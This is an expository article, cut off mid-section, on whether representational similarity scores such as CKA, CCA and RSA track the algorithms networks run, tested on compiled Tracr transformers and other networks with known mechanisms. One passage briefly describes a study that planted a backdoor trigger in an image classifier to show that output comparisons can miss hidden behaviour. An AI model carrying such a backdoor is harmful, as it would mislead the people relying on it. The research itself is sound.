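# Testing neural network similarity measures on networks whose mechanisms are known

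## What similarity scores compute, and why known mechanisms are used to check them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Usually, a procedure called training sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs fit the examples. Training produces a working program but no written account of the steps the program goes through. Two networks trained for the same job may go through the same steps or quite different ones.

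A similarity measure, or score, is a rule that gives a pair of networks one number for how alike they are inside. Machine-learning researchers use such scores to compare networks that differ in size, training data or starting weights, and neuroscientists use them to compare networks with brains. For most networks, nobody can check whether a high score means that they work in the same way, because their mechanisms are unknown. Researchers therefore also test the scores on a small class of networks whose mechanisms somebody has built in or worked out.

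### From networks to tables of numbers

Neural networks compute in stages called layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and outputs the results as a new list. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps one list of numbers for each word or word-piece in a text. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and feeds its activations, called its state, back in at the next step, so the state carries information about earlier input.

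To compare two networks, researchers run the same $n$ inputs through both and record the activations at a layer of each. The activations from one network form a table $X$, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron, which is called the network's representation at that layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two such tables and returns a single number. The rows of the two tables correspond because the inputs are the same, but the fifth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron of another, and one table may have more columns. Anyone designing a measure therefore has to choose which differences between tables to disregard, and the common measures disregard different ones.

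### What the common scores ignore

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares how the two networks arrange the inputs relative to one another. After subtracting each column's mean, one forms $XX^\top$, which holds a number for every pair of inputs, large where the layer responds to both in a similar way. CKA is the cosine of the angle between this table of pairs and the other network's, and it simplifies to

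$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks because it does not change when one rotates or reflects either table, reorders the neurons, or multiplies a whole table by a positive constant. It does change when one stretches some directions more than others.

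Procrustes distance asks how much mismatch remains after the best rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*.$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. Rotations and reflections don't affect the distance, but overall size does unless the tables are rescaled first. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt centred each table and divided it by its Frobenius norm, which keeps the squared distance between 0 and 2.

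Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive. It finds a weighted combination of columns from each table such that the two correlate as strongly as possible across inputs, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation. Because the columns can be recombined freely, applying an invertible linear map to either table does not change the score. Such a map is any mixture of rotating, stretching and shearing that another linear map could undo. SVCCA, a variant, first discards the directions in which activations vary least, typically keeping 99 per cent of the variance. Rotation and overall scaling still do not change the score, but uneven stretching can, because it can alter which directions are kept.

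Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, then correlates the two resulting lists. The measure of similarity between inputs determines which differences between networks RSA ignores. Rotating a network's activations doesn't affect the score if the measure is Euclidean distance, but it can if the measure is correlation between activation patterns, a common choice since the method was introduced.

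To see the differences, suppose a layer of two neurons receives four inputs. The first neuron outputs 1, −1, 1, −1 and the second outputs 1, 1, −1, −1, so the inputs sit at the corners of a square. $X^\top X$ has 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{32}\approx 5.66$. We can compare $X$ with three altered copies.

| Altered copy | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance (normalised) | CCA | RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) |
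|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First column only | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.50 |
| First column tripled | 0.78 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.87 |

In the rotated copy, each neuron outputs zero on two of the four inputs, whereas the original neurons never output zero. The four points still form a square, so CKA is 1. Keeping only the first column of the original table lowers CKA to $16/(5.66\times 4)\approx 0.71$. Tripling the first column and leaving the second unchanged makes the numerator $12^2+4^2=160$ and the new table's own norm $\sqrt{36^2+4^2}\approx 36.2$, so CKA is $160/(5.66\times 36.2)\approx 0.78$.

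CCA returns a perfect match in every row. For the tripled column, this follows from CCA's definition, since dividing by three undoes the change. The perfect match in the middle row is a bigger problem, because the altered layer now represents some different inputs identically. CCA misses this because it averages only over the narrower table's single column, which can be matched perfectly. The problem grows with width. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

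A measure that ignores fewer differences can give a lower score to networks that work the same way. Suppose the layer after the tripled neuron divides the corresponding weights by three. Later activations are unchanged, and the two networks carry out the same steps in different units, but linear CKA is still 0.78. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) point out in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* that this kind of rescaling preserves a network's outputs but changes its similarity to other networks. Kornblith and colleagues would answer that scale is informative, because gradient-based training is sensitive to it and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions. That is a reasonable defence for trained networks, but a much weaker one for a network whose weights were computed from a program, because training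 did not shape its scales.

### Outputs, representations and algorithms

Two networks can share their outputs, their representations or their algorithm, and sharing one does not guarantee sharing another. The algorithm, or mechanism, is the sequence of internal steps that leads from input to output, described at some chosen level of detail (defining "the same algorithm" precisely is a separate problem). Two sorting programs can produce the same output with different algorithms if one swaps neighbouring items until the list is in order and the other merges short sorted lists into longer ones. Rewriting the swapping program so that it encodes its numbers differently changes its representation but not its algorithm.

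How loosely outputs constrain representations is clearest in networks simple enough for exact analysis. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers and no nonlinearity, which multiply the input by a matrix $W_1$ and the result by a matrix $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2W_1=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1),$$

so one can reshape the hidden layer with $Q$ and have the readout undo it. CCA would ignore that much. But the hidden layer may also carry aspects of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided the readout cancels them, and those do affect CCA. The freedom is wide enough that the researchers chose weights for which the hidden activations traced the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task. They then took a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits, and altered it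 until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set.

The same analysis also partly supports the use of similarity scores. Among all the weight settings that solve the task, those most robust to small random errors in the weights share a single arrangement of the inputs, up to rotation, which is determined by the task. Training often favours small weights, which has a similar effect. Trained networks may therefore vary much less in how they represent inputs than the elephant example suggests. However, Braun and colleagues treat this as a bias of particular training methods and warn against assuming, without a separate argument, that function and representation are linked.

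Two networks can give the same outputs on every input tested and still differ on others. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to have a backdoor, a hidden response to a rare trigger. They trained it to label any picture containing a small black diamond as the digit 9. A comparison on pictures without the diamond can miss this change. Matching activations has a similar weakness, because a simplified model can closely reproduce a network's activations using approximate shortcuts that the network does not use.

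Representations can be misleading about computation even when nobody has tampered with them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network learned both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. RSA, like CKA, gives most weight to whatever varies most, so it scored this network as very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from those trained on the hard feature alone. Networks trained on several hard features also scored as less similar to one another than to networks trained only on easy ones.

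### Why ordinary trained networks cannot settle the question

That last result may be a failure of RSA, but it could also reflect a real difference between the networks. Lampinen and colleagues note that a nonlinear feature such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on" has several solutions, which draw different internal boundaries and discard different information. Two networks trained on the same hard feature might therefore have low similarity because the score is poor or because they compute the feature in different ways. We can't distinguish these explanations without knowing how each network computes the feature.

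The algorithms that ordinary networks use are generally unknown, so evaluations of similarity scores on these networks rely on some other label. Kornblith and colleagues used a layer's position in the network. They trained ten image classifiers with identical layouts from different random starting weights, then tested whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same position in another. The test succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA, 15.1 per cent with the better of two SVCCA variants, and 1.4 per cent with the mean CCA correlation. However, a score could match layers by depth perfectly and still give the same value to two networks with different algorithms.

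Ding and colleagues tested similarity scores against the networks' behaviour, using two criteria from statistical testing. A score should respond to changes that matter (sensitivity) and ignore changes that do not (specificity). A weighted form of CCA failed on specificity. Across pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting weights, it placed the two seventh layers further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA failed on sensitivity. The researchers deleted directions from a model's final layer, smallest variance first, and had to remove 97 per cent of them before CKA showed a larger difference than it did between random starts. By then the accuracy of a simple classifier using that layer had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Procrustes distance did somewhat better, crossing the same threshold with about 85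 per cent of directions deleted and 70 per cent accuracy.

The largest of these efforts, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), ran 24 measures through six tests on graph, language and vision networks. The expected similarity between networks came from their predictions in some tests and from how they were trained in others, for instance on correct or randomly shuffled labels. No measure was best everywhere; CKA ranked first for language but eleventh for graphs. *ReSi* acknowledges that two networks with identical behaviour could still differ in their internal process, which would confound the results.

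Labelling networks by training recipe is risky for a related reason. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm from the same training data. If so, a benchmark that gives all networks from similar recipes the same label will sometimes penalise a similarity score for correctly distinguishing networks that use different algorithms.

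### Two errors, and networks that can expose them

A score meant to track algorithms fails at separating if it rates two networks as alike when they run different algorithms. It fails at grouping if it rates two networks as unlike when they run the same algorithm and differ only in some nuisance, such as random starting weights or width. Either error is easy to avoid alone, since a score that always returns 1 never fails at grouping, and one that returns 1 only for identical tables and 0 otherwise never fails at separating. Avoiding both is harder because ignoring more differences helps with grouping but can hurt separating. In the four-input example, CCA is unaffected by the harmless rescaling but also by the loss of a whole column, while CKA is sensitive to both changes but gives them scores only 0.07 apart.

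Counting these errors requires pairs of networks with trustworthy labels, which researchers get mainly from three kinds of network. The first is compiled transformers, whose weights are computed directly from a written program. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) made transformers from six different programs for a single task. The second is small networks trained on modular addition (adding hours on a clock face, where 8 + 6 makes 2). Researchers have analysed these networks after training and found that they use one of a few recognisable procedures, including the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms that Zhong and colleagues describe. The third is recurrent networks in which researchers have located and charted the fixed points, the states that the network maps to themselves under constant input. Dedicated scores for these networks,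 such as dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), compare how their states evolve over time.

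## Setting up the test: what counts as the same algorithm and how to score the result

Giving networks labels such as "clock" or "pizza" requires a rule for when two networks count as running the same algorithm. The tester has to fix that rule before computing any scores, because two networks that differ under a strict rule may match under a looser one, and a high score would then be wrong under the strict rule and correct under the looser one. The tester then has to choose which networks to pair, which layers and inputs to compare, and how to turn the scores into a verdict.

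### What counts as the same algorithm

Even for ordinary programs, computer scientists have no agreed rule for deciding when two algorithms are the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) describes two extremes. The loosest rule treats two programs as the same algorithm if they compute the same function, so sorting by swapping and sorting by merging would count as one algorithm. The strictest requires identical code, so renaming a variable would produce a new algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* takes a position between these extremes, defining an algorithm as a group of essentially similar programs, and accepts that people will draw the groups differently. The earlier *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) questions whether there is one clear notion to capture. One of its examples is the Euclidean algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers,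 a name used for both Euclid's repeated subtraction and the modern version, which uses division.

There are three main ways to define when two neural networks run the same algorithm: they compute the same function, have the same circuit, or implement the same causal model at a stated level of detail. The first doesn't help here because the test compares networks whose outputs agree. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces its behaviour on a task, including the connections inside that part. Requiring identical circuits is too strict because, as Sun and Toneva note, changing the coordinates of a hidden variable or adding a variable that does nothing produces a new circuit.

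Most work on known mechanisms therefore uses the third option. A causal model is a set of variables, each computed from the input and earlier variables by a stated function. For example, the function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. One causal model of XOR computes $P$ = "$a$ or $b$" and $Q$ = "$a$ and $b$", then outputs "$P$ and not $Q$". Another computes $R$ = "$a$ but not $b$" and $S$ = "$b$ but not $a$", then outputs "$R$ or $S$". To argue that a network runs the first model, a researcher proposes an alignment, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable and states which activations stand for 0 and which for 1.

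Interchange interventions test the alignment. The researcher runs the network on (1, 1), where $P$ and $Q$ are both 1 and the output is 0, and then on (0, 1), where $Q$ is 0. Copying the activations assigned to $Q$ from the second run into the first should change the output to 1, because the model outputs 1 when $P=1$ and $Q=0$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the model's.

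### Why the level of detail has to be stated

A definition of "same algorithm" has to specify the level of description at which two networks' causal models must match. Sun and Toneva prove that if a match at some level is enough, "same algorithm" means no more than "same function". Any two networks with the same outputs on a task can each be described as a single step from input to output, and at that level their causal models are identical.

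More detailed descriptions do not rescue the rule. One can build a larger network that runs both circuits side by side and averages their outputs, and each original circuit is then a valid abstraction of the larger one. Their last construction applies whenever each circuit contains at least one variable that has no effect on the output. Lists of real numbers of any two lengths can be matched one to one, so the whole working of one circuit can be packed into the idle variable of the other. The result is a relabelling that satisfies the formal conditions for matching the two causal models. For lists of different lengths such a relabelling is necessarily discontinuous, and few people would accept it as a reading of what the network does. The formal definition permits it unless one restricts the alignments. (For recurrent networks, the corresponding notion, topological conjugacy, builds in a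 restriction by requiring the relabelling to be continuous in both directions.)

A usable label therefore has to name the causal model's variables and the kinds of alignment allowed. How many algorithms there are depends on the level of detail. Sun and Toneva's six programs are six algorithms at a fine level but two at a coarse one, since four of them sort their input and two count duplicates.

The level also affects how much a representational score can reveal. Sun and Toneva treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, an idea that underlies their Congruity procedure. They define the spread $\kappa$ of an algorithm as the largest distance between any two of its implementations, and prove that, under some technical assumptions,

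$$d(A_1,A_2)\;\le\;\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the representations of two networks that implement $A_1$ and $A_2$. If the description is very fine, the spreads are small and similar representations do imply similar algorithms. If it is coarse, the spreads are large, and the inequality allows quite different algorithms even when the representations match perfectly.

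*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), by Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, shows how the verdict on a similarity measure can depend on the level at which algorithms are compared. The researchers trained two groups of networks on handwritten digits, with an extra training objective for one group that changed how its neurons were organised. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes-based score showed no statistically significant change, although the groups differed in which parts of the input drove their outputs and in how well they coped with unfamiliar data. This counts as a failure of the three scores if the rule for "same algorithm" includes the organisation of neurons. If the rule covers only the variables and their order, one would have to show that the two groups differ at all before calling it a failure.

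### One network can fit several algorithms

A network can get more than one label even when the level is stated. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could examine every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, there were on average 535.8 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might run them. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

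As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

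These totals overstate the difficulty of labelling networks. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different groups of neurons as two explanations, but both would give the network the same label. XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four noise-free inputs, which leaves few swaps on which rival algorithms could give different results. However, a single network passed the test for both candidate algorithms, which is a problem for labelling because it makes passing for one algorithm weak evidence by itself. A better-supported label requires the network to pass for one algorithm and fail for its rivals, with the same kinds of alignment allowed in each case. Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter criterion, under which an explanation must account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

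### Choosing the pairs

If every clock network in a test is wide and every pizza network is narrow, a score that responds only to width will separate the two algorithms perfectly. This kind of overlap can arise unintentionally. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) examined how language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Models in the Qwen family shared a consistent circuit built around a few attention heads, while models from other families spread the computation over many components and had the relevant information available much earlier. In such a collection, a score that only distinguished model families would appear to distinguish circuits.

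The remedy is to cross the two factors, so that each algorithm appears with every seed, width and architecture in the test. The most informative comparison is then whether a score is higher for pairs that share an algorithm but differ in a nuisance factor than for pairs that share the nuisance factor but differ in algorithm, as it should be if the score tracks algorithms. Sun and Toneva's implementations of each program varied widely, with between 2 and 6 layers, 2 and 8 attention heads, and 32 and 2,048 numbers per position. Klabunde and colleagues varied only the training seed in the *ReSi* tests that use networks' predictions as the standard. This avoids confounding but gives little evidence about whether a score can group networks of different shapes.

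Some nuisance factors are harder to notice than width. Braun and colleagues compared two kinds of linear network that solved the same task, one with the smallest possible weights and the other with the smallest possible hidden activations. The two constraints lead to different arrangements of the inputs, so the networks' RSA similarity was imperfect even though they compute the same function. Capacity can also affect the score. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) found that the lowest-capacity vision models in its pool had the highest CKA similarity, and attributed this to their lacking the capacity to represent anything beyond what any competent classifier would.

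The networks should be equally accurate, because differences in accuracy can otherwise reveal which algorithm each one runs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that as representational similarity approached its maximum, the probability that two representations supported nearly equal accuracy approached 1. A low similarity score between an accurate network and an inaccurate one may therefore reflect their difference in accuracy. If the accurate networks all run one algorithm and the inaccurate ones another, the score will appear to separate the algorithms even if it only tracks accuracy.

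*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) compared two-layer transformers with LSTMs and GRUs, two kinds of recurrent network in which learned gates control what stays in the state. The study matched the networks for capacity and trained them on five synthetic tasks covering modular arithmetic, formal languages and the retrieval of stored associations, with eight random seeds. On a task involving nested brackets, a convergence index based on CKA was 0.90 between the two recurrent designs but only 0.55 to 0.68 between transformers and recurrent networks. The recurrent networks also performed substantially better overall under the study's fixed training procedure, so the lower scores could reflect a difference in competence rather than a different method of solving the task.

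Moderate CKA between architectures persisted even where all the networks performed near chance. Because these networks had not solved the task, their similarity cannot come from a shared solution. The study suggests that it comes from crude shared heuristics or the structure of the data. A test of a similarity score therefore needs an estimate of this baseline similarity, which could be obtained by including untrained networks or ones that failed to learn.

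### Choosing layers and inputs

When two networks have different depths, it isn't obvious which layers to compare. Taking the best match over all layers favours deeper networks, because they have more chances at a high score. When the mechanisms are known, it is better to compare the layers where interventions have located the same step of the algorithm, or the corresponding steps of two different algorithms. Testers should choose the layers before computing any scores, since trying every layer will probably turn up one that gives the result they hoped for.

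*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) shows how much layers and inputs can matter. Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they match brain recordings. Han and colleagues replaced the recordings with activations from an artificial network and tested whether the usual methods could identify its architecture from six candidates: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a transformer and an MLP-based design. The matching candidate had the same architecture and training data as the target, but usually a different random initialization. The methods were linear CKA and a regression that predicts each target neuron from the candidate's activations.

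Regression chose the right architecture for most layers but went wrong in several. It matched some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, best to the recurrent network CORnet-S. CKA always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes by little. To measure the margin, the researchers used an identifiability index,

$$\frac{s_{\text{match}}-\bar{s}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{match}}+\bar{s}_{\text{other}}},$$

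where $s_{\text{match}}$ is the score of the correct candidate and $\bar{s}_{\text{other}}$ is the mean score of the rest. The index was higher in later layers. It also depended on the images: photographs and synthetic objects gave higher values than textures and noise for every target. The texture set had only 135 images, however, against 3,000 or more in each of the other sets, and this may explain part of the gap. With far more neurons than inputs, CKA can be high for unrelated networks. If the activations are independent random numbers, $XX^\top$ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix as columns are added, so any two such tables eventually score close to 1.

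In a harder version, Han and colleagues left out the exact match and tested whether similarity to a target could distinguish 12 convolutional networks from 14 vision transformers. The two classes' CKA scores did not differ significantly at 1 of 12 layers of the convolutional network VGG13, 7 of 18 layers of ResNet34 and 7 of 24 layers of a large vision transformer. CKA failed to identify the target's architecture at those layers, but this may not count as failing to identify its algorithm, because nobody knows whether the convolutional networks and transformers had learned different algorithms.

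In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) avoided that uncertainty by building a known difference into their networks. They trained one image classifier on small photographs in ten categories, and others on copies of the photographs in which the position of one altered pixel indicated the category. The networks trained on the altered copies classified perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was absent, so they relied on it. The network trained on the original photographs did equally well with or without the pixel.

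In one version, the researchers placed the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories inside the ordinary network. When the test images contained the pixel, the RSA score between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary one was almost as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions did not mirror those distances, and all the pixel-reading networks scored low when the test images lacked the pixel. Mirroring the distances raised the score because RSA compares only the pattern of distances between inputs, and two unrelated features can produce the same pattern.

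Ordinary category structure is enough to produce such a coincidence, even if no experimenter arranges it. Dujmović and colleagues showed this with a second dataset, in which they placed the pixels using only the natural hierarchy of categories, so that positions for animate things were close together and positions for faces closer still. The network trained on these images matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Random placement gave a significantly lower score. We cannot tell from these experiments how often category structure lies behind published results.

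A single set of inputs is therefore a weak basis for judging a score. *Dogs aren't Cars* found that using only images of dog breeds, which removed the broad differences between categories, exposed disagreements between architectures that a varied set had hidden. When the algorithms are known, researchers can choose such inputs by calculating in advance which ones would make two algorithms' intermediate values form different patterns.

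### Scoring the result

Suppose a test has two algorithms, A and B, with three networks for each. Six pairs of networks share an algorithm and nine do not. In this invented example, the score gives the following values.

| | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| **A2** | | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| **A3** | | | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| **B1** | | | | 0.95 | 0.93 |
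| **B2** | | | | | 0.90 |

The mean score is 0.81 for same-algorithm pairs and 0.72 for different-algorithm pairs, but these means hide individual errors. If we compare each of the six same-algorithm scores with each of the nine different-algorithm scores, the same-algorithm score is higher in 38 of 54 comparisons, or 70 per cent, where a useless score would average 50 per cent. Four of the same-algorithm pairs score higher than every different-algorithm pair, and the other two score higher than only one each. No threshold avoids both kinds of error. A threshold of 0.86 separates all nine different-algorithm pairs but also separates two same-algorithm pairs, while a threshold low enough to group all six same-algorithm pairs also groups eight of the nine different-algorithm pairs.

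The fifteen scores come from only six networks, so they are not independent, and one unusual network affects five of them. To allow for this, a permutation test reassigns the labels to whole networks and recomputes the result for every possible assignment. Six networks can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. In the example, exchanging the labels of A3 and B1 also gives 38 wins out of 54, and the other eight splits give fewer. Two of the ten splits, including the true one, therefore reach 38 wins, which gives a p-value of 0.2.

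Three networks per algorithm allow only 10 ways to split the networks into two equal groups, so even a perfect result cannot have a p-value below 0.1. Shuffling the fifteen scores as if they were independent would wrongly give 5,005 possible arrangements and a p-value of about 0.0002 for the same result. Four networks per algorithm allow 35 splits, which lowers the minimum p-value to just under 0.03, and five allow 126.

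Scoring each network separately shows that the problem is A3. If we average over the matching networks, Han and colleagues' identifiability index is 0.11 for B1 but −0.14 for A3, which scores as more similar to all three B networks than to either of the other networks labelled A. The measure may be failing because A3 differs in some nuisance property, such as width. Alternatively, the label may be wrong. If A3 runs algorithm B, every same-algorithm pair scores at least 0.78 and every other pair at most 0.75, so the measure separates the two groups with no overlap. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, and using them to relabel A3 would be circular. Interchange interventions on A3 could provide independent evidence.

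The inputs are usually a sample too, and another set might give different scores. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* describes methods from neuroscience that treat both the subjects and the experimental conditions as random samples, so that conclusions extend beyond those tested. In tests of similarity measures, the networks correspond to subjects and the inputs to conditions, and researchers can resample both. In a small task such as modular addition, they can run every possible sum, so only the networks are a sample.

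## Building transformers from a written program

The most direct way to know a network's algorithm is to write the algorithm first and derive the weights from it. Two papers made this practical for transformers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) then introduced a compiler of the same name that turns RASP programs into weights. Most later tools build on RASP and Tracr or replace one of them.

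### The RASP language

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) works on sequences. A program starts with `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Element-wise operations, such as `indices + 1`, compute each entry of a new sequence from the entries at the same position. They correspond to MLP layers.

To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares every pair of positions and records which positions each one should read from. `aggregate` then averages the values found there. The following program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

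```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line makes each position read from itself and everything before it. The third takes the averages, which we can write as an attention pattern multiplied by the values of `is_x`:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ \tfrac12\\ \tfrac13\\ \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

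The third row, for example, spreads its attention equally over x, a and c, and one of those three is an x.

Another operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions each position reads from. If every position selects all positions with the same token as its own, the widths for "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, which is how many times each letter occurs in the word. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers.

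### From program to weights

A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Tracr must assign each variable of the program a place in this stream and a layer to compute it.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph, with `tokens` and `indices` as the starting points and an arrow wherever one variable depends on another. It then works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed in advance. Tracr stores a categorical variable as a one-hot code. Each possible value has its own direction, and the activation is 1 along the current value's direction and 0 along the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and the activation along it is the variable's value. In Lindner and colleagues' version of the example, the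 residual stream has 14 directions. Twelve hold the input tokens, the positions and a constant, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

Next, Tracr translates each operation separately. Element-wise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables when the variables are categorical. A `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head. The head scores each pair of positions, and the softmax function turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. By default, Tracr scores selected pairs at 100 and the rest at 0, so a position that selects $m$ others gives each of them a weight of almost exactly $1/m$. The weights must add up to 1 even if a position selects nothing, so Tracr puts a marker at the start of every input. It can give this marker a score of 50, so that the marker receives the attention only when no other position is selected.

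The compiler then assigns the operations to layers, placing each one after everything it depends on. It uses rules of thumb, which can produce more layers than necessary. In the example, an MLP computes `is_x` and a later attention head computes `frac_prevs`. The architecture always starts with attention and ends with an MLP, so the compiled network also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing. Finally, Tracr gives each variable its own directions, at right angles to those of every other variable, and fills in the weight matrices.

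The resulting network carries out the program on every input within the chosen vocabulary and length, apart from small approximation errors in numerical functions. The researcher knows which component computes each variable and which directions hold it. Compiling two programs for the same function gives two networks with the same outputs but different intermediate steps. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičar, 2026) did this for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b", using one program that applies the rule directly and another that breaks it into parts. The two networks' outputs matched at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four tokens.

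### How compiled weights distort a comparison

Compiled transformers look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their activations for the task (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, *INTERPBENCH*, 2024). Trained networks are thought to store many features in overlapping directions, whereas Tracr reserves separate directions for each variable in every layer, even layers that don't use it. Tracr also assumes MLP biases, absolute positions and unnormalised activations, which many newer models have dropped (*A CPU Inside an LLM*, 2026).

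These features can make different algorithms look alike. Suppose two compiled networks accept four possible tokens at four positions, with all combinations equally common. Each network stores the token and position as one-hot codes and adds one numerical variable of its own, which is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Suppose also that these two variables are uncorrelated with each other and with the input codes. If we apply the formula for linear CKA and divide out the number of inputs, the shared token and position codes each contribute 3/16 to the numerator. Each network's own variable contributes nothing there, but adds 1/16 to that network's squared norm. The result is

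$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{3/16+3/16}{3/16+3/16+1/16}=\frac{6}{7}\approx 0.86,$$

although the networks have no computed variable in common. Storing the same two variables as one-hot codes would lower the score to 0.60, so a compiler setting can matter more than the algorithm.

A tester could avoid this by comparing only the directions that hold computed variables, since the compiler lists them. But that would overstate how well the measure works on ordinary trained networks, for which nobody has such a list. A network's size can also reveal which program it was compiled from, because the program largely determines the network's width and depth.

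Grouping is an even weaker test, because compiling one program twice with the same settings gives identical weights, which any sensible measure will score as a perfect match. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream to disguise the variables, but this would not make the test harder for linear CKA or Procrustes distance, which are designed to ignore rotations.

Lindner and colleagues also compressed the residual stream by freezing the compiled weights and training a single matrix to map the stream to fewer directions. Training penalised changes to the network's output and to the output of each layer. The example network still worked with 6 directions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. It apparently stored each token's target position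 as a single number instead of a one-hot code. The compiler's description of the network was no longer exact, though whether the algorithm was new depends on the level of detail used to describe it.

### Strict interchange intervention training

Gupta and colleagues address this problem by training a new transformer from random weights while forcing it to use the compiled network's intermediate steps. Their method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), uses the swaps described in the previous section during training instead of as a test afterwards.

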